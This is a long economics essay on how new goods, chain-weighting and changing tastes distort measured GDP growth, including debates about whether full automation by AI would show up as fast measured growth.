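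There is some indirect evidence for the formula in the way people invest. Many accept much lower returns on bonds than on shares, which suggests that they strongly dislike risk and that γ is high. But they also save at modest interest rates even though they expect to be richer later, which suggests that γ is low. In Trammell's model, the interest rate is

r = δ + γ(g_C − g_L),

where δ is the rate at which people discount the future out of impatience, and g_C and g_L are the growth rates of consumption and of the range of products. Suppose the interest rate is 3%, δ is 1% and consumption grows by 2% a year. An economist who ignored new products would conclude that γ is 1. If the range of products were growing by 1.5% a year, γ would really be 4, closer to what people's caution about risk suggests.

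Trammell doesn't claim that new products are the main explanation for this pattern. People might also value future spending highly because they will have developed expensive habits, or because their neighbours will be richer too. The evidence is compatible with a growing range of products but can't be used to measure how fast that range grows.

### Would enough money make the past attractive?

Part of the appeal of owning a million horses is that nobody else has as many. Trammell thinks this distracts from the question of what goods do for people, and suggests two ways to remove it. We could multiply everyone's horses equally, so that the person with a million is still middle class, or compare the well-being of whole societies, since one person's gain in rank is another's loss. His intuition is that the middle-class modern person would still be better off. Status can't explain Rothschild's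 case either, since his rank didn't help him against an infection.

Over shorter periods, people may well prefer the money. In The Money Illusion's *The modern world*, the blogger would choose 2011 over 1900 at the same dollar income, but would happily go back to 1973. He would sell his house near Boston, buy one in the Hollywood hills and put up with missing the internet. Some of that attraction is status after all, or at least scarcity. The hills have room for only so many houses, so he would not get the same bargain if everyone else went back with as much money.

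Many new goods are also what Trammell calls bigger loaves, meaning they offer nothing that a larger quantity of old goods could not. DeLong's draft *20 Century* compares the hours people had to work to buy goods from the Montgomery Ward catalogue in 1895 with the hours needed for similar goods in 1997. A bicycle fell from 260 hours to 7.2, and a hairbrush from 16 hours to 2. A rich person in 1895 could already buy as many of either as they wanted.

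Goods that meet an old need in a new way are harder to classify. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, stress that people have always wanted light, clean clothes, mobility and relief from illness. With enough money, people could meet some of these needs using old goods, but not others. A wealthy family could hire servants to do the laundry, so a washing machine gave it little that was new. Cars are a less clear case. As Bresnahan and Gordon point out, horses could go anywhere but were slow and dirty, while trains were fast but ran only where enough people wanted to travel together. Owning more horses would not have made any of them faster. Serious infections often had no effective treatment at any price.

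The same good can also give the rich more of something they already had and give everyone else something entirely new. DeLong recalls Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1887), whose narrator wakes in the year 2000 and finds people listening to live orchestras at home by telephone. The narrator says his own century would have considered this the limit of human felicity. Someone as rich as Rothschild could have hired an orchestra, though it would have been less convenient than a recording.

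DeLong's comparisons show that estimates of growth depend heavily on whether one starts from past incomes or present living standards. According to official figures, American output per worker grew about eightfold between 1867 and 1998, from $7,500 to $60,000 at 1998 prices. But a worker with $7,500 in 1998 could spend some of it on antibiotics, a television and an apartment with central heating, while a worker in 1867 could buy only goods that existed then. When DeLong asks how many times the average income someone in the past would have needed to live as well as people do now, he concludes that growth has been "off the scale".

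The reverse question of what income today would match an average life in the past does have an answer. DeLong considers an official commission's estimate that statistics had overstated inflation by about one percentage point a year. If the same error applied back to the Civil War, output per worker would have grown 32-fold instead of eightfold. He infers that an average worker just after the war lived as well as someone on $4,000 a year in 1998, although dividing $60,000 by 32 gives only about $1,900. Either way, he finds the result unreasonable, because people that poor could not afford most of the new goods and so gained little from their invention.

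The example of horses and phones fits his objection. In new-era terms, the arrival of phones at $1 multiplies a person's real income by 1 plus half their income in dollars. Real income triples for someone with $4 but rises only 10% for someone with 20 cents. In old-era terms, a person with $1 could accept two horses as full compensation for losing phones, but no number of horses would compensate anyone with $2 or more. A single price index for everyone would hide these differences. They also help make sense of the broader statement in *Cornucopia* (DeLong 2000) that even lower-middle-class households in relatively poor countries live in ways that past rulers would "in many respects" envy. A family can have medicines that Rothschild lacked and still have much worse housing than he did.

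The assumption that utility is bounded is a claim about which baskets people would choose, and it needs to hold only for the old goods taken together. Nobody can observe a ceiling on utility, but that is not a reason to reject the assumption. Utility scores only rank baskets, so economists could relabel the scores for horses to rise without limit, and this would not change whether people prefer two horses and two phones to any number of horses.

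Bresnahan and Gordon imagine someone with $1,000 to spend from the 1893 Sears catalogue, the 1993 one, or both. They think most people would use both, spending the first few hundred dollars at 1893 prices, when work trousers cost $2.29, and the last few hundred on modern inventions such as video recorders. Even at very low prices, people soon have enough of the old goods and want something different. This shows that the benefit of old goods diminishes, but not that it has a limit below the standard of modern life. The only evidence for such a limit comes from hypothetical choices such as Horii's, which people may answer differently. Someone in good health who dislikes modern life might accept a fortune to live in 1826, but someone who depends on insulin would soon die without it.

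## Why measured growth depends on the prices and the route chosen

The shopper with two Sears catalogues could buy at both years' prices, but anyone comparing the total output of two years has to choose a set of prices to value it. When a good has become vastly cheaper, that choice can change the result by a factor of billions.

In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021), AI safety researcher John Wentworth notes that American real GDP has grown roughly sixfold since 1960. Yet he guesses that his laptop, smartphone and internet connection would each have cost at least a hundred times the average annual income in 1960, if anyone could have supplied it at all.

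Wentworth's explanation is the effect seen with loaves and computers. When a good becomes much cheaper, output grows far less at the new prices than at the old ones. He applies this to transistors, whose price he takes to have fallen at least a trillionfold. The transistors on one modern chip would be worth billions of dollars at 1960 prices, while all the transistors of 1960 are worth almost nothing at today's prices. Measured at today's prices, most of 1960's output therefore consists of things that are still expensive, such as housing. He concludes that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has revolutionised least.

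Some people argue that AI's effects will be gradual because real GDP has grown smoothly through every earlier upheaval in technology. Wentworth thinks real GDP could look smooth even after a sudden jump in AI, because statisticians would recalculate it at the prices that held after the jump, and something would still be expensive, such as paintings by the old masters.

### How much of the argument survives

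The American figures that puzzled Wentworth are chain-weighted, as he acknowledges, and so are those of most other rich countries. Chaining makes a large difference to the long-run lesson, though he thought otherwise. Suppose people always spend 5% of their budget on transistors while the price falls a trillionfold, the quantity rises a trillionfold, and the output of everything else stays the same.

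| Prices used | Growth in total output |
|---|---|
| Those of the final year | 5% |
| Those of each year in turn (chain-weighted) | 4-fold |
| Those of the first year | 50-billion-fold |

The chained figure is a trillion raised to the power of 0.05, or about 4. Transistors keep adding to measured growth as long as people spend a substantial share of their budget on them. That share shrinks if the price falls faster than the quantity rises, which depends on both demand and technology. Chained GDP therefore doesn't automatically track the goods that technology has changed least. Old paintings are also a poor example, because GDP counts only new production, so the resale of a Rembrandt adds only the dealer's fee.

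Some of Wentworth's readers objected that cheap goods ought to have a low weight, since one more transistor is now worth very little. In 1960, a rich person might have paid the price of a hundred houses for one smartphone, but not for each of a hundred smartphones. Valuing every modern phone at the price of the first one greatly exaggerates their total value. Using earlier prices can also make trivial changes look enormous. For example, nobody can produce a bottle of wine from the 2058 harvest today at any cost. It may be cheap in 2059, but few people will consider that an important change.

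Trammell makes a similar argument against abandoning chaining and valuing future output at today's prices. He argues that if someone turned the oceans into orange juice, the result would be a weird world of free orange juice, but the economy would not have exploded in any meaningful sense. The oceans hold about 1.3 billion cubic kilometres of water. At $2 a litre, the same volume of juice would be worth more than 20 million times what the world now produces in a year.

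Wentworth later added that GDP at 1960 prices is not a good measure of well-being either. He still thought it showed how strange the present would look to someone from 1960. But the figure of 20 million comes from the price of juice and the size of the ocean, so it doesn't measure how strange an ocean of juice would look.

Wentworth is right that smooth GDP growth is weak evidence of smooth technological progress, since a good with a tiny share of spending can improve greatly with almost no effect on the total. But a sudden jump would probably show up in chained figures as it happened. Suppose the goods that AI makes cheaper start at half of all spending, and their output grows tenfold in two years while their share falls steadily to 10%. Their share averages 30%, so chained output still doubles, growing about 41% a year. Wentworth accepts that rapid progress in one sector can raise chained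 growth for a few years.

His explanation of slow growth is also fairly convincing. He points out that even house-building changed greatly between the 1830s and the 1960s, with lighter timber frames, plywood and indoor plumbing. Recent progress has been concentrated in information technology. Measured growth is an average weighted by spending, so it rises more when many industries improve moderately than when a small one improves enormously. Slow growth may therefore reflect narrow progress.

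### When the route makes no difference

Chaining avoids relying on a single year's prices, but it uses the prices of every year along the way, which makes the result path dependent. If having plenty of one good leads people to spend a larger share on another, the order in which the two goods grow seems likely to affect the total.

Measured growth does not depend on the prices or the route chosen if everyone has the same homothetic preferences and these never change. We can then treat the population as a single buyer with a utility score U that rises by 1% when every quantity rises by 1%. Here xᵢ is the quantity of good i, pᵢ is its price, and Uᵢ is the amount that one more unit of it adds to U.

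1. The share of spending on good i is σᵢ = pᵢxᵢ / Σ pⱼxⱼ.
2. Since prices are in proportion to the benefit of one more unit, we can replace each price with Uᵢ, which gives σᵢ = Uᵢxᵢ / Σ Uⱼxⱼ.
3. If every quantity rises by 1%, the goods together add 1% of Σ Uⱼxⱼ to utility. By the choice of score, they also add 1% of U. So Σ Uⱼxⱼ = U, and σᵢ = Uᵢxᵢ / U.
4. Measured growth is g = Σ σᵢgᵢ = Σ Uᵢxᵢgᵢ / U. Here xᵢgᵢ is the number of extra units of good i per year, and multiplying it by Uᵢ gives the utility those units add. The sum is therefore the rate at which U is rising, and g is the growth rate of U.
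5. Compounding g from start to finish gives the final U divided by the initial U. Since U depends only on the quantities at each date, the route between them can't affect the result.

The formula C = (√h + √p)², which treats horses and phones as good substitutes, meets these conditions. Suppose someone goes from one of each to four horses and nine phones. C rises from 4 to 25, a 6.25-fold increase. If the horses come first, C goes from 4 to 9 and then to 25. If the phones come first, it goes from 4 to 16 and then to 25. The extra horses reduce the phones' share of spending from a half to a third, so the phones contribute less to growth when they come second. The horses contribute more when they come first, which exactly offsets this.

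Samuelson and Swamy (1974), in *Invariant Economic Index Numbers and Canonical Duality*, showed that a true cost-of-living index is the same at every standard of living if and only if preferences are homothetic. Hulten's *Divisia index numbers* (1973) is a standard reference on path dependence in the continuously chained index. Trammell says that index-number specialists have long understood the problem but too many other economists have forgotten it.

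### Where the proof fails

The proof fails at the third step if people divide their budgets differently as they become richer. No utility score then rises by 1% whenever all quantities rise by 1%, so Σ Uⱼxⱼ can't be replaced by U. Measured growth is the rate at which utility rises, divided by Σ Uⱼxⱼ. For a single buyer with fixed tastes, it is still positive when the buyer is becoming better off and negative when the buyer is becoming worse off. But the divisor, which turns a gain in utility into a percentage, now depends on the mix of goods the buyer has at the time, so the same total gain in utility can add up to different percentages on different routes.

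The earlier example in which c units of a good give c/(1 + c) units of well-being shows how large the effect can be. Someone starts with one horse and a one-ninth share of a phone, and ends with nine horses and a whole phone, which is nine times as much of both.

| Order of growth | Continuously chained index |
|---|---|
| Horses first, then phones | 17.9-fold |
| Both in step | 9-fold |
| Phones first, then horses | 6.1-fold |

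There are nine horses for every phone at both the start and the end. With homothetic preferences, the spending shares would therefore be the same at both dates, but here the share spent on horses falls from 74% to 26%. If the number of horses grows first, each good grows while its share of spending is high, about 66% on average. If the number of phones grows first, the average is only 41%. Well-being rises from 0.6 to 1.4 in every case.

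Someone could also get more horses, then more phones, then go back to one horse and finally to a ninth of a phone. They would end up with exactly what they started with, but the index would be 2.9 times as high, even though every price in the calculation is correct and the person's tastes never change.

The proof also requires everyone to have the same preferences. If they don't, moving income between groups changes the spending shares even when total output stays the same. Trammell notes that weaker assumptions about preferences can be enough if one also restricts how technology develops. For instance, if all quantities always grew at the same rate, there would be only one route.

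### A good that goes in and out of fashion

Changes in taste can have the same effect as changes in income. Imagine an economy in which people always spend $10,000 in total and only the output of scarves can change.

| Stage | Scarves | Price | Share of spending | Chained index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | $1.00 | 1% | 1.000 |
| Scarves come into fashion | 100 | $10.00 | 10% | 1.000 |
| Production doubles | 200 | $5.00 | 10% | 1.100 |
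| Scarves go out of fashion | 200 | $0.50 | 1% | 1.100 |
| Production halves | 100 | $1.00 | 1% | 1.095 |

Doubling scarf production when scarves are 10% of output raises the index by 10%, while halving it when they are 1% of output lowers the index by only 0.5%. Every price and quantity is back where it began, but the index is about 9.5% higher. After ten such cycles, it would be about 2.5 times its original level. If scarves became plentiful while out of fashion and scarce while in fashion, the index would fall instead.

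Economists call this kind of discrepancy chain drift. Part of the drift comes from applying a single share to a large change in quantity. The Fisher formula reduces it to 6.8%, and continuous chaining reduces it to 6.4%. More frequent measurement can't remove the rest, because people valued scarves more when production was rising than when it was falling.

The Covid-19 recession may have created the conditions for drift in actual statistics, because spending patterns and industries' ability to produce changed at the same time. In *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, Baqaee and Burstein (2023) use the episode to argue that chained GDP and consumption are unreliable when tastes are changing. In a 2021 draft, they simulate it with a model of American industries. In one version, measured consumption could end up as much as 6% higher after the recovery, even though every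 price and quantity had returned to its earlier level. This happens if demand shifts before production falls and also shifts back first. A different order of events would produce a different drift.

### What a correction needs to know

Economists can remove the effect of the route by holding tastes and the standard of living fixed. Baqaee and Burstein ask how much income people would have needed at the old prices to be as well off as they are now, judged by their present tastes. A chained index weights the price changes of the 1950s by what people bought then, while the corrected index weights them by what people with today's tastes and standard of living would have bought at 1950s prices.

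Suppose total spending and the price of health care both rise fourfold, while the price of manufactured goods stays the same. Health care's share of spending rises steadily from 30% to 50%. Its average share is 40%, so the chained price index rises by a factor of 4^0.4, or 1.74, and real consumption rises 2.3-fold. But if the share rose only because people became richer or their tastes changed, the corrected index uses 50% throughout, so it doubles, and real consumption also doubles. If the share rose only because health care became more expensive and people didn't cut back much, the chained figure is right.

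The correction therefore requires economists to separate the effect of prices on spending from the effects of income and taste. They need today's spending shares and the elasticities of substitution between goods. With a constant elasticity θ, the cost of today's standard of living at the old prices, relative to its cost now, is

[Σ bᵢ(pᵢ₀/pᵢ₁)^(1−θ)]^(1/(1−θ)),

where bᵢ is good i's share of spending today, pᵢ₀ its old price and pᵢ₁ its present one. The formula doesn't contain income elasticities, which describe how spending on each good responds to income, or any record of how tastes have changed. Today's shares already reflect both.

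Baqaee and Burstein applied this approach to American productivity between 1947 and 2014. Productivity would have grown by 78% if industry shares had stayed as they were in 1947, but it grew by 60% because spending shifted towards industries with slow productivity growth, which economists call the Baumol effect. If that shift came entirely from rising incomes and changing tastes, the corrected growth is about 46%. They made a similar calculation for consumption per person between 1947 and 2019. It grew 4.3-fold on the chained measure, and about 3.5-fold if prices had no effect on spending shares. The true figure could be anywhere between these extremes, depending on how readily people substitute one good for another.

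Jaravel and Lashkari (2024), in *Measuring Growth in Consumer Welfare with Income-Dependent Preferences*, compare households with different incomes, which avoids the need to estimate elasticities. In a chosen base year, each household's real consumption equals its spending. They calculate each household's inflation rate over the following year, given what it buys, and estimate how that rate varies with real consumption. If richer households face lower inflation, moving up to a higher standard of living has become cheaper, so a given rise in spending is worth more. They adjust growth accordingly and repeat the procedure for the next year.

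The adjustment divides ordinary real growth by 1 + Λ, where Λ is the percentage by which cumulative inflation since the base year changes when real consumption is 1% higher. If Λ is −0.1, ordinary growth of 2% becomes about 2.2%. The method requires detailed data on prices and household budgets, and it assumes that a poor household would spend like a rich one if it had the same income. Researchers can allow for differences in age or education, but not for unobserved differences in taste.

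In American data for 1955 to 2019, Jaravel and Lashkari found that prices rose by about 875% for the poorest households and 700% for the richest. Measured in 2019 prices, the correction lowered growth in average real consumption from 2.07% to 1.89% a year, or from 270% to 232% over the whole period. The change is modest for 64 years of growth, but it is larger than the gap between using only old spending shares and using only new ones in each yearly comparison.

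With 1955 prices, the correction would raise growth instead. Jaravel and Lashkari explain the reversal with burgers and mobile phones. As people become richer, they spend a larger share on phones, which also become cheaper relative to burgers. With early prices as the base, people gain more than the usual figures suggest, because phones become cheaper as people want more of them. With late prices as the base, people in the past were better off than the usual figures suggest because, being poorer, they mostly wanted burgers, which were relatively cheap at the time. Both answers are correct, so removing the effect of the route doesn't remove the effect of the prices.

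The two corrections also conflict. Baqaee and Burstein use early prices, as Jaravel and Lashkari do when their base year is 1955, but the first correction lowers measured growth and the second raises it. Baqaee and Burstein attribute the whole shift in spending over time to income and taste, and spending shifted towards goods whose prices rose quickly. Jaravel and Lashkari look at what richer households buy in a given year, and find that those goods had lower inflation. Part of the shift over time may therefore have been a response to prices, or a change in taste unrelated to income.

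Neither method avoids the problem of goods that had no earlier price. Baqaee and Burstein assume that statisticians have measured every price and quantity correctly. If an old price in their formula becomes infinite and θ is above 1, the formula reproduces Feenstra's finite correction for new goods. If θ is below 1, today's standard of living would have cost an infinite amount, as in the case of horses and phones.

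Jaravel and Lashkari's method is also harder to apply when incomes rise a great deal. To measure present living standards at 1955 prices, they need to know how price changes in the 1950s would have affected someone as well off as an average American in 2019. The richest households of 1955 provide some evidence. But if the average person in the future were richer than anyone alive today, no household's current budget would provide evidence of how today's price changes would affect someone that rich.

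## How inventing new goods can slow measured growth

As in the earlier bread example, a new good whose output grows slowly can lower measured growth even if output of the old goods grows as fast as before.

### Food and string quartets

Trammell and Jones illustrate this with an economy that produces only food until someone invents the string quartet. In the version on Trammell's blog, food output always grows by 5% a year. Output of quartets, once it is more than negligible, grows by 1% a year. Well-being is the sum of the benefits from the two goods, and the benefit from c units of either one is

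u(c) = ū + (c + c̄)^(1−θ)/(1−θ).

Here ū is the most benefit the good can provide, and the constant c̄ is set so that having none of the good provides no benefit. The parameter θ, which is greater than 1, measures how quickly people tire of having more. If θ is 2 and ū is 1, the formula becomes c/(1 + c), as in the example of horses and phones.

One more unit then adds 1/(1 + c)² to well-being, or roughly 1/c² for people who already have plenty. Since prices are proportional to these marginal benefits, spending on a good is proportional to 1/c. If people have twice as many units of food as of quartets, they spend half as much on food. Since food output grows about 4% a year faster than quartet output, spending on food falls by about 4% a year relative to spending on quartets. The table starts in the year when people spend the same amount on each, and growth compounds continuously.

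| Years since equal spending | Food's share of spending | Measured growth | Real GDP (start = 1) | Food output (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0% | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 27% | 2.1% | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 12% | 1.5% | 2.9 | 12 |
| 100 | 2% | 1.1% | 5.3 | 148 |

After 50 years, for example, growth is 12% of 5% plus 88% of 1%, or about 1.5%. In an economy that never invented quartets, food would be the only product, so real GDP would grow as fast as food output, rising 12-fold over those 50 years instead of less than threefold. Yet people there would have no music and only as much food as people in the economy with quartets.

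How fast growth slows depends on θ. After 50 years, growth is down to 1.1% if θ is 3 and 2.1% if θ is 1.5. Growth also falls more slowly in Trammell and Jones's own version, because the 5% and 1% are growth rates of productivity and workers can move from growing food to playing music. In that version, with θ at 2, growth after 50 years is about 2.1%. Growth ends up close to 1% in every version.

### Taking the quartets away

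Suppose people with 4 units of food gain access to one quartet each, food output then grows tenfold, and the quartets gradually disappear. The table uses the formula c/(1 + c) and a continuously chained index.

| Stage | Food | Quartets | Well-being | Real GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| Quartets arrive | 4 | 1 | 1.30 | 5.1 |
| Food output grows tenfold | 40 | 1 | 1.48 | 8.6 |
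| Quartets disappear | 40 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| Same food growth, but no quartets at any point | 40 | 0 | 0.98 | 10 |

People end up with ten times as much food as they had at the start, and no less of anything else they had then. Yet real GDP is 77% lower than at the start. If nobody had invented quartets, real GDP would be ten times its starting level.

The gap has two causes. While people had quartets, they spent most of their income on them, so the tenfold rise in food output raised real GDP by only 67%. Losing the quartets also lowered the index by more than gaining them had raised it, because people had much more food by then and, as with horses and phones, would have given up far more of it for a quartet. With homothetic preferences, the two routes would give the same total.

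Trammell and Jones reject the defence that GDP measures production and was never meant to measure well-being, because a world with infinitely more GDP need not be better. The table suggests that GDP can also fail to measure production. Production is the same in the last two rows, at 40 units of food, but real GDP is more than 40 times as high in one as in the other.

Growth returns to 5% once the quartets are gone. A government that cared only about the growth rate could therefore ban them, accept a deep recession while they disappeared, and report faster growth every year after that.

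### Full automation followed by 1.5% growth

Trammell's earlier post, *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), applies the same idea to full automation, where machines can do every task in production. His model economy begins with a single good, whose output grows by 2% a year. A breakthrough then automates the production of everything people would otherwise have made and makes it possible to produce a new good.

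If x is the quantity of the old good and y the quantity of the new one, each person's well-being is ln x + y. One more unit of the old good adds 1/x, which falls as people consume more of it, while one more unit of the new good always adds 1. The breakthrough comes when x is 1. At that point, one more unit of either good adds the same amount to well-being and costs the same to make, so demand for the new good is still zero.

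For the next 14 years, productivity in both goods grows by 30% a year. People keep one unit of the old good and put all the extra capacity into the new one, because more of the old good would now add less to well-being than the same amount of the new one. By year 14 the economy can produce about 67 times as much as before, and each person has 66 units of the new good.

After that, productivity in the old good grows by 100% a year, and productivity in the new good stops growing. Each time output of the old good doubles, its marginal benefit halves, and so does its price. Spending on it therefore stays at 1/67 of the total, and the good adds 100% ÷ 67, or about 1.5%, to annual growth.

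| Period | Growth with the new good | Growth without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the breakthrough | 2% | 2% |
| The next 14 years | 30% | 30% |
| From then on | 1.5% | 100% |

The new good here goes on sale at exactly its reservation price, so there is no surplus above the launch price missing from the statistics for Hausman's or Feenstra's methods to recover. All prices and quantities are also recorded correctly.

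The figure of 1.5% is also a fair measure of how much people who have the new good would pay for another year of progress. After year 14, the old good raises their well-being by about 1 a year, as much as one extra unit of the new good would, and they already have 66 units. In the economy without the new good, well-being rises by the same amount each year, but this counts as 100% growth because the old good is the only one. The low figure does not mean that technology has stalled, or that the economy growing at 100% is the better one to live in.

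The old good keeps its 1/67 of spending because its benefit is logarithmic, and a logarithm rises without limit. If the benefit had a ceiling, the good's share of spending would shrink towards zero, and so would measured growth, even if output of the good were accelerating fast enough to become infinite by a fixed date.

### Slow growth without human-only tasks

Economists who doubt that AI will bring very fast growth often cite the Baumol effect. In the usual version, the slow part of the economy is the work that machines can't do. According to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the productivity of machines at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. Automating a task therefore helps mainly because a rapidly improving machine replaces a slowly improving human. The tasks that remain with humans are weak links that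 hold back the rest. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix, which a computer can do very quickly, although a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links.

The argument holds only if machines remain unable to do some tasks and people won't accept substitutes for what those tasks produce. Critics often reply that few goods seem to meet both conditions. Handmade crafts meet the first, but most people could do without them. Someone who expects machines to do everything can therefore dismiss the argument.

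That reply is not enough to answer Trammell's example, because machines produce both of his goods and no task requires a human. Growth slows because the breakthrough not only automated existing production but also gave people something new to spend their money on, and productivity in the new good happened to stop rising. In a 2025 interview with Epoch AI, he called this kind of effect "Baumol after full automation".

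Goods in fixed supply can slow growth in the same way. Trammell mentions natural beaches, historical artefacts and cleared flight paths for private jets. If people eventually spend most of their income on these, measured growth will be low however fast everything else grows. Like quartets, these goods slow growth only because people are free to buy them. Trammell points out that a ban on renting out beaches and artefacts would remove that obstacle to explosive growth, though it would also leave people worse off.

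### Does the result come from the preferences?

In the comments on Trammell's 2025 post, the physicist Jess Riedel objected that neither automation nor the novelty of the second good mattered much to the result. He proposed a variant with the same preferences, but in which people could always have made both goods. Productivity grows quickly in one and slowly in the other. At first people make only the fast-growing good. Once they have enough of it, they begin to buy the slow-growing one, and measured growth falls towards the slower rate. This fall comes from the shift in tastes, without any change in technology.

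Suppose the two rates are 5% and 1%, so that growth starts at 5% and gradually falls towards 1%. If AI triples both rates, growth falls towards 3% instead. That is lower than the original 5%, but three times the 1% it would have approached without AI. Riedel inferred that the past remains a reasonable guide, because there is little reason to think that such shifts in taste will occur more often with AI-driven progress than they did with earlier progress.

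The preferences matter a great deal. If the quartet example instead uses the formula C = (√h + √p)², which treats the two goods as good substitutes, the slowdown reverses, even though each good grows at the same rate as before. Fifty years after spending on the two goods is equal, food takes 73% of the budget and growth is 3.9%. Growth then rises back towards 5%.

Trammell accepted that his example was basically the Baumol effect if the second good had always been possible and merely too expensive. He also agreed that if AI only sped up growth along its existing path, the past would be a good guide and measured growth would almost certainly rise, unless tastes happened to shift towards a slow-growing good just as AI arrived. But he expects the technology behind full automation to change which goods exist as well as how fast people can make them. In that case, the same technology would cause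 both automation and the shift in spending, so it would be no coincidence if they came together. The shift also need not come soon. He noted that at 30% growth the economy would before long be several orders of magnitude larger, and spending could turn towards a slow-growing good at any point during that growth.

Riedel then asked what people could never make without full automation, even with unlimited time. He could think only of contrived cases, such as a human artist's painting of a real, fully automated economy. If an ordinary economy could eventually have produced a little of the second good, spending would have moved towards it anyway. He thought we could learn more about future growth by asking what people want than by predicting which industries will improve fastest. He expected fast growth as long as some people wanted things without limit, such as computers the size of Jupiter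 or the exploration of other galaxies.

The challenge is a good one, but it sets no time limit. A 30-year forecast depends on when goods arrive, so a good that would otherwise have taken five centuries counts as new. It is also hard to know how much people would want goods that nobody has seen. AT&T could not predict demand for mobile phones even when it had a working network. Riedel's point about unlimited wants is stronger, but it holds only if output of the things people want without limit can grow quickly.

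By the end of the exchange, the two disagreed mainly about how likely the effect was. Trammell had changed the post's title to mention new goods and said he would be surprised if those goods outweighed the boost from automation. He later told Epoch AI that it would be "pretty weird" if the effect kept growth as low as it is today indefinitely. He thought it more plausible that measured growth might be unimpressive for a while as the world began to look very different.

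### Will new goods need people?

Another commenter on Trammell's post, the economist Karthik Tadepalli, thought the outcome depended largely on whether the new goods would need human labour. He conjectured that technology has mostly replaced labour in making existing goods, while new labour-intensive goods and services have kept arriving, taking a growing share of spending and pushing up wages. If AI's new products also depend on human labour, productivity in making them may rise slowly, but he expects no such stagnation if machines can make them with little human help. Trammell replied that measured growth could be slow even if the output of every good were accelerating, as long as spending kept moving to newer goods.

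In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved. He describes an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When there was only one copy, they valued it much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, the value of the human-made print fell a lot, while the value of the AI print did not change. If that result holds more widely, output of some human-made goods will grow slowly, because making more copies removes part of what buyers are paying for.

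In the same interview, Trammell answers by imagining an economist in medieval Mongolia predicting the effects of automation. The economist might expect people to have all the horses, yogurt and yurts they wanted and to spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented many other things to buy, most of which did not need a human performer, and the share of spending on singers stayed tiny. Trammell expects the same to happen again, though he says it could go either way. If he is right, something other than a shortage of people would have to limit the supply of the new goods.

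### Will new goods grow more slowly?

Inventing new goods does not always slow measured growth. Trammell acknowledges that output of semiconductors, a newer good, has grown much faster than output of musical performances. He suggests two reasons why an economy that invents more goods might still grow more slowly.

One reason is learning by doing, where producers become more efficient as they gain experience. A new good is expensive at first, so producers make little of it and gain experience slowly, while makers of established goods are already past the prototype stage. But learning by doing could also make a new good's costs fall faster than an established good's, because costs often fall by a similar percentage each time cumulative output doubles. Doubling the total from a hundred units takes far less production than doubling it from a billion, so a new good's total can double several times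 before an old good's doubles again.

The other reason is that research has to cover more goods. Suppose a fixed number of researchers can raise productivity by 5% a year if they all work on one good. If they divide their time equally between n goods, and discoveries about one don't help with the others, productivity in each rises by 5%/n a year, which is 2.5% for two goods and 0.5% for ten. Some growth models use this mechanism to explain why growth has not accelerated despite a large rise in the number of researchers. The goods in those models are usually close substitutes, so people would be better off with fewer goods that improved faster. But if the benefit of each good has a ceiling, people may prefer more goods and slower growth.

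In such an economy, the usual evidence that GDP tracks prosperity would still hold. Countries with higher GDP would be better places to live, because they could afford more of every good on sale. Boom years would be better than recessions, and both GDP and living standards would rise over the long run. But a future in which people invented ten goods could be better than one in which they invented two, even though its measured growth would be lower. Historical data can't show whether this is true of the real world, because they cover only one of the possible paths.

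New goods could also speed up growth. In the 2025 example, suppose that after year 14 productivity in the new good grew by 100% a year and productivity in the old one stopped growing. Measured growth would then be over 98%, because the new good accounts for 66/67 of spending. In the quartet example, a fast-growing new good raises growth only temporarily. If quartet output grew by 20% a year, growth would be 12.5% when people spent equally on both goods. But people would soon have so many quartets that their spending shifted back to food, and 25 years later growth would fall to 5.3%. For a new good to raise growth permanently, people must keep spending a large share of their income on it even as it becomes plentiful.

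Under full automation, the number of researchers would also no longer be fixed. If machines multiplied research effort by 100 while the number of goods rose from one to ten, each good would get ten times as much research as the original one did. If improvement were still proportional to research, each good would improve by 50% a year instead of 5%. Research per good would fall only if the number of goods grew by a larger factor than total research effort.

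## How a stream of new goods can keep measured growth steady

A single new good can raise or lower measured growth for a while, but a steady succession of them can hold measured growth constant for centuries, even if nothing in the economy grows exponentially.

Suppose people consume the same quantities of food, housing and everything else every year, so real GDP doesn't grow. Someone then invents a new good. For ten years it takes 10% of spending, while its price falls by a third and its output grows by 50% each year. It therefore adds 10% of 50%, or 5 percentage points, to annual growth. By the end of the decade its output is 58 times what it was at the start, and everyone who wants the good has it. Output then levels off, while the price keeps falling until the good takes only 1% of spending. Another new good takes its place and goes through the same ten years.

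Real GDP grows 5% a year throughout. Each new good raises it about 1.6-fold, so after ten new goods and a hundred years it is about 132 times its starting level. People still consume exactly as much of the original goods as they did at the start, but they now have ten more kinds of goods to buy.

The figure of 132 is somewhat high because it applies the 10% share to a whole year's growth in one step. The Fisher formula gives growth of about 4.2% a year and a 62-fold rise. In the final year the original goods still take 81% of spending, and total output at that year's prices has risen by only 23%. People could therefore afford only 23% more of the original goods than they had before, not 62 or 132 times as much.

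The first new good raises the index from 1 to 1.6, while the tenth raises it from 81 to 132, an increase about 80 times as large. To do this, the tenth good only has to take the same share of people's spending as the first did. It doesn't have to be 80 times as useful. It also doesn't have to use 80 times as much energy or material, which matters for arguments that physical limits must soon end growth. Few real products take 10% of spending, but ten products with 1% each would have the same effect.

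### Horii's theory of steady growth

American real GDP per person has grown at a nearly constant rate since about 1830. Growth theorists usually explain this with models in which the quantity, quality or variety of goods increases exponentially. Horii points out that statisticians calculate yearly growth first and derive the level of real GDP from it. If the growth rate is steady, real GDP therefore rises exponentially, whether or not the quantity or quality of any single good does.

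His simplest example is an economy that produces only medicines. One new medicine arrives each period.

| Periods since launch | Price of a dose | Doses used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 | 1 |
| 1 | $1 | 2 |
| 2 or more | Free | 3 |

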